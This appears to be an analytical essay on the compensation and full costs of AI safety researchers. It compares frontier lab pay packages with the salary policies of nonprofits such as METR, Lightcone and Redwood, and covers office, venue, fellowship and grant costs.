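The nine-figure offers of 2025 are an even worse guide to a typical safety researcher's pay. Meta offered packages worth up to $300 million over four years while it was staffing a new AI laboratory, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. Meta offered one researcher, Andrew Tulloch, bonuses worth $1.5 billion. He declined but joined a few months later. The hires named in the review had built reasoning models, run Apple's AI models or founded companies, and none was known mainly for safety work. At most a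 few dozen people in the world could expect such an offer.

These offers affected ordinary pay indirectly, because OpenAI responded by giving employees more shares and letting new hires' shares vest faster. But Muppidi's *OpenAI's Stock Compensation Reflect Steep Costs of Talent Wars* reports that OpenAI told investors its share-based pay had already grown more than fivefold in the year before Meta's recruiting drive.

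### What one offer is worth

A hypothetical researcher can choose between a frontier AI company offering $350,000 in base salary plus $400,000 a year in shares and a nonprofit offering $250,000. The $350,000 is the bottom of Anthropic's base salary range, and the $400,000 is invented. The table values the shares first at the stated price and then at half of it, using the same tax rates as the budgets in the previous section.

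| | Shares at the stated price | Shares at half the price |
|---|---|---|
| Base salary | $350,000 | $350,000 |
| Shares, per year | $400,000 | $200,000 |
| Total compensation | $750,000 | $550,000 |
| Take-home pay | $413,000 | $315,000 |
| Pay given up at the nonprofit, before tax | $500,000 | $300,000 |
| Pay given up at the nonprofit, after tax | $252,000 | $154,000 |

If the shares were worth half as much, the gap would fall from $500,000 to $300,000. Even if they turned out to be worthless, a researcher with this offer would give up $100,000 by choosing the nonprofit.

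A 50% discount is probably too large for Anthropic's shares after the lock-ups end. The researcher could sell each installment as it vested and buy something safer, and the price could rise before then as well as fall. Some discount still makes sense, because a researcher who leaves after a year loses the later installments, and a bad year for the company could threaten both the job and the value of the shares. A larger discount makes sense for OpenAI's shares as long as staff can't choose when to sell.

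After tax, this gap is about $21,000 a month at the stated price and $12,800 at half price. Free housing worth $4,180 a month, the advertised rent for a one-bedroom in San Francisco, would close about a fifth of the gap at the stated price and a third at half price.

### Whether the pay moves people

There seems to be no public count of how many people move between safety nonprofits and frontier labs. The best evidence comes from universities, but even there it is hard to tell how much of the movement is due to pay.

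*Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future*, by Sanders and Schneier (Nature, February 2026), cites a 2025 study based on nearly seven million papers. The study found that highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry the following year than ten-year veterans with average citations. This ratio compares two extremes and doesn't show how many people leave. For example, if one veteran in 10,000 moved each year, one in 100 of the younger researchers would. Companies also offer computing power and data that universities lack, so some of these researchers might have moved for much less money.

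Sanders and Schneier argue that universities and "mission-driven labs" shouldn't try to match company pay. They want universities to raise pay for students and junior researchers, limit raises for prominent professors, and compete by offering intellectual freedom and a public purpose. Their main reason is that science depends more on teams than on lone geniuses, and they cite studies in which papers by larger groups had more impact. Those studies don't show that a team can easily replace its best member. A nonprofit with 20 or 30 staff may have only one person who can lead a particular line of research, and a flat pay scale makes it easy for a company to recruit that person.

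Evidence that people will accept less money for work they value is more useful to nonprofits. Sanders and Schneier cite studies in which researchers accept industry jobs that allow publication at salaries about 20% below those of similar jobs that forbid it. A 20% discount on the $750,000 offer is $150,000, less than a third of the $500,000 gap. The nonprofit's advantage is probably smaller still, because frontier labs let their safety researchers publish some work. A nonprofit would have to make up the rest with something else, such as independence or a better use of the person's time.

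Some people have left AI companies to start nonprofits. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center in Berkeley. Barnes also left OpenAI and built the team at the center that became METR. Daniel Kokotajlo left in 2024 and later started a forecasting nonprofit in Berkeley. He expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth, though OpenAI later let former employees keep theirs. Others have moved from nonprofits to companies, including Evan Hubinger, who left the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for Anthropic. These well-known cases are too few to establish which direction is more common, and Christiano and Barnes left when lab shares were worth far less. More recently, Barnes said that company pay was making it harder for METR to recruit, but the remark came in a discussion of METR's need for donations.

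Very high pay doesn't always keep people. Kabir mentions a researcher who joined Meta for a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion and left after a year. Anthropic's listing could also make leaving easier. An employee who has sold $10 million in shares can live on a nonprofit salary without much sacrifice, while a colleague with large grants still to vest has a strong reason to stay. If more Anthropic staff join nonprofits over the next year or two, they will probably be early employees, and their departures may cluster around the lock-up dates.

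The field doesn't necessarily lose a researcher's work when they leave a nonprofit for a lab. Anthropic's alignment posting includes research on AI control, Redwood's specialty, so someone who moved from Redwood to that team could keep working on the same problem with closer access to the company's models. Some lab safety jobs are more about products. Google DeepMind's senior role, for example, involves building safety training into Gemini, which the company would need someone to do anyway. The loss to the field is clearest when a researcher leaves an organization like METR, which exists to judge the labs from outside.

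Pay in shares also gives lab researchers a personal stake in the company's success. Anthropic's leaders seem to worry about this. Fortune (2026) reports that the company now asks job candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. One candidate wrote on an anonymous forum that they had honestly answered that they wouldn't be happy.

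## How safety nonprofits set their salaries

A nonprofit has no shares to offer, so it has to decide how much of a company's pay to match in cash. Safety nonprofits in the Bay Area set very different salaries. In 2024, Redwood paid its chief scientist about $315,000 and FAR.AI paid a research scientist about $136,000, although both organizations work mainly in Berkeley.

### Matching companies' base salaries

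METR tries to match the frontier labs' base salaries, and its advertised pay has risen quickly.

| Advertised | Job | Base salary |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Research scientist | $158,000–365,000 |
| 2024 | Research engineer | $180,000–420,000 |
| March 2026 | Research staff | $250,000–450,000 |
| June 2026 | Research staff | $285,548–503,116 |
| August 2026 | Cyberforensics specialist | $402,048–578,583 |

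In 2024 METR advertised for scientists and engineers separately, with a salary range about 15% higher for engineers. It combined the two jobs in a March 2026 listing, *Member of Technical Staff, Research*. By June it was offering more (METR, 2026), and the June range was still listed in August in *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*. The specialist salary comes from *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics*.

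The June range is close to what the labs offer. It starts about $64,000 below Anthropic's range for alignment researchers and ends $3,000 above it. METR's lowest research salary is also above $253,000, the most Google DeepMind lists for an ordinary safety researcher before bonus and shares.

In an older notice on its job board, METR described its pay as "competitive with Bay Area tech roles (excluding equity)". It still excludes equity from the comparison, but it now matches the salaries of companies that pay more.

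A researcher can still give up a lot of pay by joining METR. The hypothetical lab offer was $350,000 in salary and $400,000 a year in shares. If METR matched the salary, the researcher would earn 47% of the lab's total compensation, or 64% if the shares turned out to be worth half as much. METR also matches retirement savings up to 8% of salary, but that adds only about $23,000 a year at the bottom of its salary range.

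### A fixed discount

Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs Lighthaven and the discussion site LessWrong, pays each employee 70% of a conservative estimate of what they could earn in a similar industry job. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, bases the estimate on a previous salary, an actual job offer or the opinion of outsiders who know the industry. In 2024 the median salary was about $160,000, which implies an industry salary of about $229,000. The average was about $190,000 because the chief technology officer, who had made more than $400,000 before joining, earned about $300,000.

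The rule does not specify what counts as industry pay. When Lightcone announced it in 2021, Habryka said it meant roughly 30% less than the highest offer a person could get, except in extreme cases. This works well enough for web developers and generalists, who make up most of Lightcone's staff, but it is much less clear for a machine learning researcher whose best offer is mostly shares in a frontier lab.

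The rule also means that two people can get different pay for the same job. It rewards staff for finding outside offers, which some of them might accept. Habryka didn't mind this, and he encouraged people to look seriously at other jobs even after he had made them an offer, so that both sides could be confident in the choice.

### Published pay bands

Coefficient Giving sets pay by grade. In May 2026, its salaries ranged from $151,800 for a senior program associate to $319,500 for a senior program officer, according to Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*, whose job summaries are AI-generated and may contain mistakes. Coefficient Giving puts 15% of each salary into a retirement account, leaving about $129,000 to $272,000 in cash.

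With salary bands, people at the same grade earn similar amounts whatever other jobs they could get. Pay is easy to predict and there is less to negotiate. But the people with the best outside offers give up the most pay by staying, so they are the most likely to leave.

The table applies all three rules to two people a nonprofit wants to hire for the same research job. One has the $750,000 lab offer, and the other's best alternative is a university post at $180,000. The $250,000 salary band is invented.

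| Pay rule | Researcher with the lab offer | Researcher with the university offer |
|---|---|---|
| Match the lab's base salary | $350,000 | $350,000 |
| Pay 70% of total compensation | $525,000 | $126,000 |
| Pay 70% of base salary | $245,000 | $126,000 |
| Pay a fixed band | $250,000 | $250,000 |

If a nonprofit counts shares as part of the lab's offer, hiring the researcher with that offer at a 30% discount costs $175,000 a year more than matching the lab's salary alone. "Market pay" can therefore cost less than discounted pay if it means matching only the salary.

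### Salaries in tax filings

American charities must file a yearly tax return, Form 990, that lists the pay of their officers and best-paid staff. These are the 2024 figures, rounded to the nearest thousand dollars and excluding benefits.

| Organization | Chief executive | Listed research and technical staff |
|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | $272,000 | $141,000–315,000 |
| METR | $243,000–248,000 | $145,000–268,000 |
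| Center for AI Safety | $321,000 | $144,000–192,000 |
| FAR.AI | $229,000 | $135,000–136,000 |

METR's row combines two columns from ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, because a related organization paid part of some salaries that year. METR had two chief executives, presumably at different times. Redwood's lower figure is for a researcher who left in July, and some of the other low figures may also cover only part of the year.

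The filings come out too late to be a good guide to current pay. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), for example, signed its 2024 return in November 2025. The lowest salary METR offered researchers in June 2026 was more than anyone listed on its 2024 return had earned.

Redwood seems to base pay more on what people could earn elsewhere than on rank. Its chief scientist earns more than its chief executive, and in 2022 it paid one researcher $384,872, about 40% more than its president, according to ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc*. But the chief scientist and the chief executive each earned almost the same in 2024 as in 2023, even though company offers grew. These figures predate the grant of more than $70 million that Redwood is now receiving.

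The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports university researchers, has a similar pattern. It employed the co-directors of MATS in 2023. Lucido, a site that compiles nonprofit pay, lists them at $143,000 and $155,000, and one of the charity's machine learning engineers at $182,000.

Top pay has risen at some organizations. At the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, the highest salary rose from $221,000 in 2023 to $321,000 in 2024, according to Lucido's *Center for AI Safety Inc*. MIRI paid its president $236,614 in 2024, about $30,000 more than the year before, according to Civic Intelligence's *Nate Soares*. MIRI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025) lists one person at $599,970. Nobody else listed earned more than $297,000, excluding benefits and other extras.

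FAR.AI follows a fourth rule. According to Civic Intelligence, it told the tax authorities that it sets wages by looking at what nonprofits of similar size, field and location pay. That probably helps explain why its research staff earned less in 2024 than the bottom of METR's advertised range for scientists that year. Nonprofits that all copy one another can keep paying far less than companies for a long time. If one large organization starts paying more than the rest, as METR has, the others' benchmark rises too.

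### How much of the pay is due to rent

Redwood's chief scientist earned more than twice as much as FAR.AI's research scientist. Seniority accounts for some of the difference, and outside offers probably account for much of the rest. Rent can't explain it, because staff at both organizations face the same Berkeley rents.

Comparing Bay Area salaries with those at an organization elsewhere gives a rough idea of how much rent adds to pay. The EleutherAI Institute, which researches how to interpret and align AI models, began as an online group with no particular tie to the area. In 2024 it paid a researcher $104,000 and its lead researcher $165,000, according to Lucido. The table compares these salaries with the bottom and top of METR's range for scientists in 2024 and for research staff in June 2026. The 2026 comparison assumes that EleutherAI has raised pay by 10% since 2024.

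Living costs account for about $25,000 of each gap. Based on the rents, prices and taxes in the earlier budgets, a single person renting a one-bedroom would need that much more salary in Berkeley to be as well off as in Pittsburgh.

| | Bottom, 2024 | Top, 2024 | Bottom, 2026 | Top, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | $158,000 | $365,000 | $286,000 | $503,000 |
| EleutherAI | $104,000 | $165,000 | $114,000 | $182,000 |
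| Gap | $54,000 | $200,000 | $172,000 | $321,000 |
| Explained by living costs | $25,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Left over | $29,000 | $175,000 | $147,000 | $296,000 |
| Share explained by living costs | 46% | 13% | 15% | 8% |

In 2024, living costs could explain nearly half of the gap at the bottom of the scale but only an eighth at the top. By 2026, they explained little at either end.

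The remainder is an upper limit on the effect of outside offers, because it also includes every other difference between the two employers. For example, METR has more money and may hire more experienced people. Coefficient Giving's salary bands provide a second comparison, since its staff can work remotely and don't need to pay Bay Area rents. If its lowest and highest salaries replace EleutherAI's, living costs account for 19% of the 2026 gap at the bottom and 14% at the top. Grantmaking is a different job, but this also suggests that rent accounts for only a small part of METR's pay.

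Rent matters more for someone who lives in San Francisco. At the bottom of the scale, renting a one-bedroom there would require about $65,000 of extra salary, which is more than the 2024 gap and 38% of the 2026 gap. At the top, a researcher who needed a two-bedroom would require about $90,000 extra, or 28% of the 2026 gap.

The change in METR's pay since 2024 is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on finding a comparable job. The bottom of the salary range for scientists rose by nearly $128,000, while Berkeley rents have been rising by only 3–5% a year. Even if a one-bedroom now costs $200 a month more than in 2024, about $4,000 in extra salary would cover that, which is about 3% of the increase. Nearly all of the rest must come from competition with companies or from METR hiring more senior people.

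The bottom of METR's salary range also rose faster than the top, by 81% compared with 38%. That is surprising if company offers mainly push up pay for the best-known researchers. Companies may now be competing for junior researchers too, or METR may have stopped hiring at that level.

Rent explains much more of the salary for staff whom the labs aren't trying to hire. For a junior employee on $90,000 with no better offer from a company, living costs can explain the entire $24,000 difference from an equivalent salary in Pittsburgh. This isn't true of every job outside research. METR offered $209,000–276,000 for its Head of Operations role in 2024, well above the minimum for a research scientist, perhaps because good operations managers can also find well-paid work in technology companies.

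### Does higher pay bring in better people?

The argument for market pay is that higher salaries widen the applicant pool, the people hired as a result are worth more than they cost, and funders can afford to pay them.

Higher salaries almost certainly do widen the pool of candidates. *Considerations on Compensation*, an essay by a software engineer who donates to MIRI, responds to Lightcone's 2021 announcement by listing reasons why people who already support the work stay in industry. Some of these reasons are that a typical nonprofit salary makes it hard to buy a home within reach of a Bay Area office or to have children.

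A nonprofit job may do less for a software engineer's career than a job at a big technology company, and the lost future earnings could exceed the pay cut itself. People who keep a high salary also have savings to fall back on if their plans change. The essay adds that high pay could attract engineers who had never heard of the organization, but probably not those who know about the cause and doubt that it matters.

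Supporters of discounted pay reply that a pay cut screens for commitment. A person who gives up $70,000 a year to join probably cares about the work, while a well-paid job attracts people who only pretend to. In the 2021 debate over Lightcone's policy, some critics said Lightcone could just fire anyone who turned out not to care. But this is difficult because someone who mainly wants money or influence may do good work for years while steering the organization in a worse direction.

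A pay cut is a crude test of commitment, because it also selects for people with savings, cheap housing and no children. A parent who needs three bedrooms may have to turn the job down, however much they care about AI safety.

When a nonprofit matches base salaries, its pay still screens for commitment among applicants with lab offers, but not among those with lower offers. A researcher with the $750,000 lab offer still gives up $400,000 a year by joining at $350,000, which is surely enough to show commitment. A researcher with the university offer gets a $170,000 raise. METR therefore has more reason to check the motives of applicants who don't have lab offers. Its hiring process includes paid work tests and an in-person trial of about two days, which probably measure skill better than motives.

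### Are they worth the cost?

A slightly better hire can be worth a much higher salary when the job has a lot of influence. Coefficient Giving expects each of its grantmakers to direct at least $10 million a year. If an extra $100,000 a year in salary attracts someone who makes those grants 1% more useful, the gain at least covers the extra salary. Research is harder to value, but the same reasoning applies to a person who leads an important project.

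Offering a new hire a higher salary tends to mean raising everyone else's pay too. METR's 2024 return lists 11 paid people. If they all still worked there, bringing each of them up to the June 2026 minimum for researchers would cost about $606,000 a year. If raising the minimum brought in only one more researcher, adding that person would cost METR about $892,000 a year, including a $286,000 salary and the $606,000 in raises. If it brought in five, the raises would add about $121,000 a year per new researcher on top of their salaries.

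This calculation slightly understates the value of the raises to METR, because they also make the 11 existing staff less likely to leave. Replacing a good researcher takes months, and METR could easily lose more than $606,000 worth of work if two or three existing staff went to labs. The raises are a poor deal only if most of the existing staff would have stayed anyway.

A nonprofit can limit how much one high salary raises others by setting pay individually, as Redwood did in 2022 when it paid one researcher more than its president. This saves money, but colleagues may resent it, and it rewards people who threaten to leave. Publishing a salary band avoids that problem, but the nonprofit loses the flexibility to set pay individually.

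### Is the money available?

In 2021, critics of Lightcone's discount argued, correctly at the time, that effective altruism, the movement that funded most AI safety work, had more money than it could spend. In November 2022, the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX wiped out one of the movement's largest fortunes. By 2024, Lightcone was asking the public for donations to cover an expected shortfall of $1.9 million.

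Other organizations have had similar swings. Redwood's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, and it drew on savings until its new funding arrived. MIRI spent nearly $5 million more than it took in during 2024. Funding is plentiful again in 2026, but a nonprofit that raises salaries now is committing itself for years, because cutting pay is much harder than holding it down. One-off bonuses or larger reserves would be safer for an organization that depends on one or two funders.

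High salaries may also put off some donors. One donor to AI safety charities said staff who could earn more elsewhere have less reason to mislead donors about the value of their work, so fully competitive pay made them nervous. This concern counted for only about 2% of their decisions. The head of the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, said the group had paid well below private-sector rates for much the same reason.

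*Considerations on Compensation* gives less weight to the risk of bad publicity. It argues that newspaper readers would be hardly more shocked by a charity paying engineers $500,000 than by one paying $300,000. It also guesses that donors who care about the long-term future won't mind, but says that someone should check. METR now offers more than $500,000 and has a broad group of funders. This is weak evidence that donors accept such salaries, because most of these funders probably decided to support METR before its pay reached that level.

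Worrying about how salaries look can itself cause harm. Habryka, who has also helped run the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker that supports AI safety work, said that suspicion of self-dealing made it hard to offer grantmakers highly competitive salaries. The fund had trouble hiring for years. A small grantmaker that can't pay for full-time staff may take months to answer applicants, which affects many more people than its own employees.

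### Why Lightcone stops at 30%

During Lightcone's 2024 fundraiser, someone suggested halving its salaries. Habryka rejected the idea, saying that Lightcone's generalists were good at their jobs and could earn much more elsewhere, and that it didn't make sense to ask people to give up more than 30% of their pay.

The figures support Habryka. Lightcone's staff already earned about 70% of their industry pay, so halving their salaries would have left them with about 35% and cut the median from $160,000 to $80,000. After rent and other basics, a single person renting a one-bedroom in Berkeley has about $1,450 a month left on $80,000, compared with about $5,350 on $160,000.

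The savings would also have been too small to close the shortfall. Lightcone budgeted $1.4 million for its six core staff, so halving that would have saved at most $700,000, a little over a third of the amount needed. The disruption from losing even one or two people could have offset much of the savings.

It is less clear why the limit should be 30% and not 20% or 40%. The best evidence is that other researchers accept about 20% less for a job that lets them publish, so a 30% cut is probably already too much for some good candidates. This practical argument is stronger than a 2021 defense of the discount, which held that staff should fairly bear some of the cost because they also want the work to succeed. Nearly everyone benefits if AI is safer, so it seems odd for a few hundred employees to pay a large share.

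Habryka was thinking mainly of generalists and software developers, and the limit is hard to apply to researchers with large share grants. A nonprofit would have to pay the researcher with the $750,000 lab offer a salary of $525,000 to keep the sacrifice to 30%, which is above the top of METR's June range.

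## The full cost of a researcher, a fellowship place and a grant

### From salary to full cost

A researcher costs an employer much more than the salary. The full cost also includes payroll tax, benefits, a desk, meals, a share of the operations staff and smaller items such as insurance. It excludes computing, which costs the same wherever the researcher lives.

Lightcone's 2025 budget gives a rough idea of how much taxes and benefits add to the cost of an employee. The $1.4 million for its six core staff comes to about $233,000 each, which is $43,000 more than the average salary of roughly $190,000. Payroll tax would have accounted for about $14,000 of the difference, leaving about $30,000 for health insurance and other benefits. The average salary is approximate, so the benefits figure could easily be off by $5,000.

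The table applies this to two researchers in Berkeley, a senior one earning $250,000 and a junior one earning $114,000. The junior salary leaves a single person in a one-bedroom with as much money after the basics as $90,000 would in Pittsburgh. Each desk costs $800 a month, the price at Mox. Lunch and dinner are catered on 230 working days at $15–20 per meal, which is Mox's estimate. Every five researchers share one operations coordinator, who is paid the same as the junior researcher. That ratio, the junior researcher's benefits and the last cost in the table are assumptions.

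| | Junior researcher | Senior researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | $114,000 | $250,000 |
| Payroll tax | $8,700 | $15,100 |
| Benefits | $20,000 | $30,000 |
| Desk | $9,600 | $9,600 |
| Meals | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Share of an operations coordinator | $32,100 | $32,100 |
| Insurance, accounting, equipment and travel | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Full cost | $202,400 | $354,800 |

The senior researcher costs about 1.4 times their salary and the junior one nearly 1.8 times theirs, because a desk and a share of the operations staff cost the same for both. For a funder, the senior researcher therefore costs less than 1.8 times as much as the junior one, although the senior salary is 2.2 times as high.

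The $32,100 for operations may be too low. Lightcone budgeted another $330,000 for accounting and dedicated software staff, or $55,000 for each of its six core employees, though some of that paid for software work that a research nonprofit wouldn't need.

Higher rent also costs the employer more than the raise that covers it. A researcher in Berkeley needs about $24,000 more in salary to match Pittsburgh's standard of living. The employer pays 7.65% payroll tax on that raise and must give the operations coordinator the same raise, a share of which counts toward each researcher's full cost. That full cost therefore rises by about $31,000. For a researcher renting in San Francisco, the raise is $64,000 and the full cost rises by about $83,000.

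### Desks and meals

Mox charges $800 a month for a desk and $3,200 for a four-person private office, which is also $800 per person. Two catered meals a day over 20 working days cost another $600–800 a month per researcher, so food can cost about as much as the desk.

An ordinary office can be cheaper than Mox, even though Mox describes its prices as subsidized. WeWork's *535 Mission St* lists two-person offices in downtown San Francisco from $1,140 a month, or $570 per person. That price excludes taxes and fees and requires a 12-month commitment, while Mox rents by the month and includes events and a gym. Mox's members are mostly paying extra to be around people doing similar work. In a planning note, Mox asks how much value it adds over WeWork, which probably depends on how often conversations between members change their research.

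Dividing Mox's spending by the number of people who use the building shows the subsidy. Mox's *An incubator & community space in SF* reports that 50–80 people work there on a typical day, so spending of about $130,000 a month comes to $1,600–2,600 per person. This overstates the cost of a desk, since the spending also pays for events, of which Mox hosted 377 in its first year. If Mox reaches its target of 120–150 daily users and its spending settles at the expected $160,000 a month, the cost would fall to about $1,100–1,300 per person. A desk would then cost $3,000–6,000 a year more than the figure in the table, and donors would cover the difference unless events or other programs brought in enough.

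Office rent can be a small part of the full cost. Mox expected to spend $1.5 million in 2026, with 40% going to staff, 30% to rent and utilities, 25% to office supplies and 5% to events. Rent and utilities for its 40,000 square feet come to about $450,000 a year, or $11 a square foot. The building has room for more than 300 desks, so at full occupancy they would cost at most $125 a month per desk. The price is low partly because the building is in a run-down area, beyond walking distance of many of the labs.

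Berkeley has two comparable offices, FAR.Labs and Constellation. FAR.Labs, a coworking space run by FAR.AI, breaks even or makes a slight loss. According to FAR.AI's *Announcing FAR Labs, an AI safety coworking space*, members' dues cover the daily running of the office, grants pay for programs, workshops and visitors, and members get desks, meeting rooms, and lunch and dinner every day. The announcement doesn't give a price, but dues that cover nearly all the costs are probably higher than Mox's for the same service. Mox believes that it also costs less per member than Constellation, but it wrote this while asking for donations, which gave it a reason to look frugal.

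METR has considered moving to San Francisco's Financial District to be close to the labs, according to Mox's planning note. If the move doubled the cost of each desk to $1,600 a month, the full cost of a senior researcher would rise by less than 3%, so a small improvement in the research would justify it. If the staff also moved across the bay, salary costs could rise by several times as much as desk costs.

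### What owning a venue adds

Lighthaven, Lightcone's venue in Berkeley, had about $3.6 million of expenses in 2025 and $3.2 million of revenue. The expenses included $1 million of mortgage interest and about $300,000 of property tax. Without those two, it would have made a surplus of about $900,000.

Owning Lighthaven costs Lightcone about $49 per square foot a year, more than four times what Mox pays to rent its building. That figure covers interest, property tax and a budgeted $180,000 for utilities and internet, spread over 30,000 square feet. But Lighthaven is also a hotel with about 100 beds, and Lightcone would get some money back if it sold the property. Lightcone has also applied for a property tax exemption. If the exemption is granted, Lightcone would get a refund for the time the application was pending, which would bring Lighthaven close to breaking even.

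Lightcone had expected the venue to nearly break even, with $2.6 million of expenses and $2.55 million of income. Revenue was $650,000 higher than expected, but expenses were $1 million higher. The budget and the accounts may group some costs differently, but the venue still needed donations in a busier year.

Lightcone used about $3.1 million of donations in 2025, and 45% of that went to its venue, Lighthaven. About $400,000 covered the venue's shortfall, and another $1 million went to a mortgage payment put off from 2024. The remaining $1.7 million paid for LessWrong and Lightcone's other projects. At the end of 2025, Habryka expected to shut Lightcone down and start selling Lighthaven if Lightcone couldn't raise at least $1.4 million for the following year.

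Whether donors got good value depends on what event organizers at Lighthaven would otherwise have paid. Lightcone has a rough idea of this from the way it set prices for organizations it already knew. It asked each organizer for the highest price at which they would still choose Lighthaven over their next best option, estimated what the event would cost to host, and charged the midpoint. If an event cost $40,000 to host and the organizer's highest price was $80,000, Lightcone charged $60,000.

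On average, organizers valued their events at twice the hosting cost, as in this example, so they paid about three-quarters of the most they would have paid. If that held for every event in 2025, organizers paid Lighthaven $3.2 million but would have paid up to about $4.3 million. That is more than the $3.6 million it cost to run, so the $400,000 from donors was in effect part of a $1.1 million discount for organizers. Many organizers are charities themselves, so raising the price would mostly have shifted the cost from Lightcone's donors to theirs.

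The $4.3 million measures what organizers said Lighthaven was worth to them, not what the next best venue would have charged. An organizer might be willing to pay $80,000 for Lighthaven even if a plain hotel were available for $30,000, because the event would go better. The organizers also knew that a lower answer would get them a lower price, so they may have understated the value, and many raised their estimates after the event. Habryka thinks Lighthaven costs much more per square foot to run than a low-margin hotel but much less than a dedicated conference center, such as the Oakland Marriott.

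### A place on a fellowship

MATS will pay $1,600 a week for its 12-week program in early 2027, or $19,200 in total, on top of free housing, travel, office space and weekday meals, according to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*. Constellation's Astra Fellowship lasts five months and pays $8,400 a month. It also provides an office, shared meals and research managers, but Constellation doesn't list housing. The Anthropic Fellows Program lasts four months and pays $3,850 a week in the United States. Constellation handles applications for the Anthropic program and runs its Berkeley workspace.

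MATS is the easiest of these to cost in full. Ryan Kidd, one of its two executive directors, put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800 for the 2026 programs. MATS says the summer program offered a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing. If the $40,800 included both, $13,800 was left for everything else. A room in Berkeley for 12 weeks costs about $3,900 at Zumper's average rent, and $1,000 seems reasonable for travel. That leaves about $8,900, or $740 a week, for the office, meals and staff. A desk and ten catered meals would take about $360 of the weekly amount, and the other $380 would pay for roughly a tenth of a research manager's time.

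The table uses the new MATS stipend and assumes that Astra and the Anthropic Fellows Program also spend $740 a week on the office, meals and staff.

| | MATS | Astra | Anthropic Fellows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 12 weeks | 5 months | 4 months |
| Stipend | $19,200 | $42,000 | $66,700 |
| Housing and travel | $4,900 | None listed | None listed |
| Office, meals and staff | $8,900 | $16,000 | $12,800 |
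| Cost per place, without computing | $33,000 | $58,000 | $79,500 |
| Cost per week | $2,750 | $2,680 | $4,590 |

A week at MATS costs about the same as a week on Astra. Astra pays a higher stipend, but MATS spends the difference on housing and travel. The Anthropic Fellows Program costs about 70% more per week because of its stipend, which is equivalent to $200,000 a year. That is more than FAR.AI or the Center for AI Safety paid any of the research staff listed on their 2024 returns. Anthropic also uses the program to recruit, and more than 40% of fellows in earlier cohorts received a full-time offer, so it may be paying partly to evaluate job candidates.

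Computing can cost more than everything else combined. MATS offers up to $16,000 a month for computing on technical tracks, and the other two programs offer about $15,000.

A MATS place probably costs well over $33,000. If the $40,800 excluded computing, the new figure would be $45,000. These estimates also cover only the cost of adding one more fellow to a program that already has managers and an office, so the average cost is higher. MATS received about $20.9 million in 2025, when it was supporting about 200 fellows a year, which is more than $100,000 per fellow. That overstates the cost of the 12-week program, because the money also paid for computing and extensions, and some of it may have been for later years.

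More than 80% of the fellows who apply for an extension get another 6 to 12 months at $7,680 a month, which adds $46,000–92,000 in stipend alone. The total cost of funding a fellow is therefore often several times the cost of the initial 12-week place.

MATS raised its stipend by 28% between the summer of 2026 and the following winter, which added $4,200 to the cost of each place. MATS was probably responding to what other programs pay, since the increase brings its stipend closer to Astra's. Rent is an unlikely reason, because fellows don't pay any. A 20% rise in Berkeley rents would add only about $800 to what MATS spends on housing each fellow, or about 2% of the cost of a place.

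### Berkeley and London

MATS and Anthropic both run their programs in Berkeley and London, but MATS, unlike Anthropic, pays the same stipend in both cities. Assuming a room in London costs £1,000 a month (about $1,330), MATS saves less than $300 by housing a fellow there for 12 weeks rather than in Berkeley. Office and staff costs could differ by more than that, but London doesn't look like an obvious way to save money on a MATS place.

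Anthropic pays fellows £2,310 a week in London, or about $3,070. This is 20% less than in Berkeley and saves Anthropic about $13,500 per fellow over four months. The University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program*, a notice for graduate students, lists the same rates and adds that benefits vary by country.

Living costs don't seem to justify Anthropic's lower rate in London. The same salary goes about as far there as in Berkeley, so a London fellow on 20% less has lower real pay. Anthropic probably pays less there because British employers do, so fellows' outside offers are lower. MATS keeps real pay roughly equal between the two cities, while Anthropic saves money by following the local job market.

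Constellation says Astra also has a secondary base for UK-based fellows at the London Initiative for Safe AI, a shared research center. Astra lists a single stipend of $8,400 a month, so it may follow the same rule as MATS.

### What a small grant buys

Many people start in AI safety on a grant paid directly to them. The Long-Term Future Fund specialized in these grants. It made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million between 2017 and its closure in 2026, according to EA Funds, which ran it. The average grant was about $43,000 over that period and $34,600 in the year to March 2023, when the fund accepted 263 of 878 applications (30%).

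Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, expects most grants to be below $150,000 and few above $300,000. It starts with about $1 million, enough for six grants of $150,000, but hopes to raise much more. EA Funds argues that small grants matter because many large funders don't make them, and whether a pilot project happens often depends on a first $25,000.

The next table shows how many months of work each amount would fund for one person. It assumes the same standard of living in each place, that of an employee earning $90,000 in Pittsburgh. Matching it takes an income of $154,000 in San Francisco, $114,000 in Berkeley and about $117,000 in London. In the United States, the grantee also pays the employer's half of payroll tax and an assumed $10,000 for health insurance. A desk costs $800 a month everywhere except Pittsburgh, where the assumed cost is $400.

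| | Cost of a year | Months from $25,000 | Months from $43,000 | Months from $150,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | $185,000 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 9.7 |
| Berkeley | $142,000 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 12.6 |
| London | $127,000 | 2.4 | 4.1 | 14.2 |
| Pittsburgh | $112,000 | 2.7 | 4.6 | 16.1 |

A $150,000 grant therefore pays for less than 10 months in San Francisco, 14 in London and 16 in Pittsburgh. Someone who took a room in Berkeley instead of a one-bedroom could work nearly two months longer. A grant at the low end, $25,000, pays for about seven weeks in San Francisco, which is hardly enough time to run a pilot and apply for the next grant.

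In practice, the Long-Term Future Fund's grantees lived on much less. In early 2023 it paid one person $30,000 for six months of alignment research and another $35,000 for eight months of alignment work. These grants equal $60,000 and $52,500 a year, less than a third of the San Francisco figure. People on such grants lived somewhere cheap, shared a home or used their savings.

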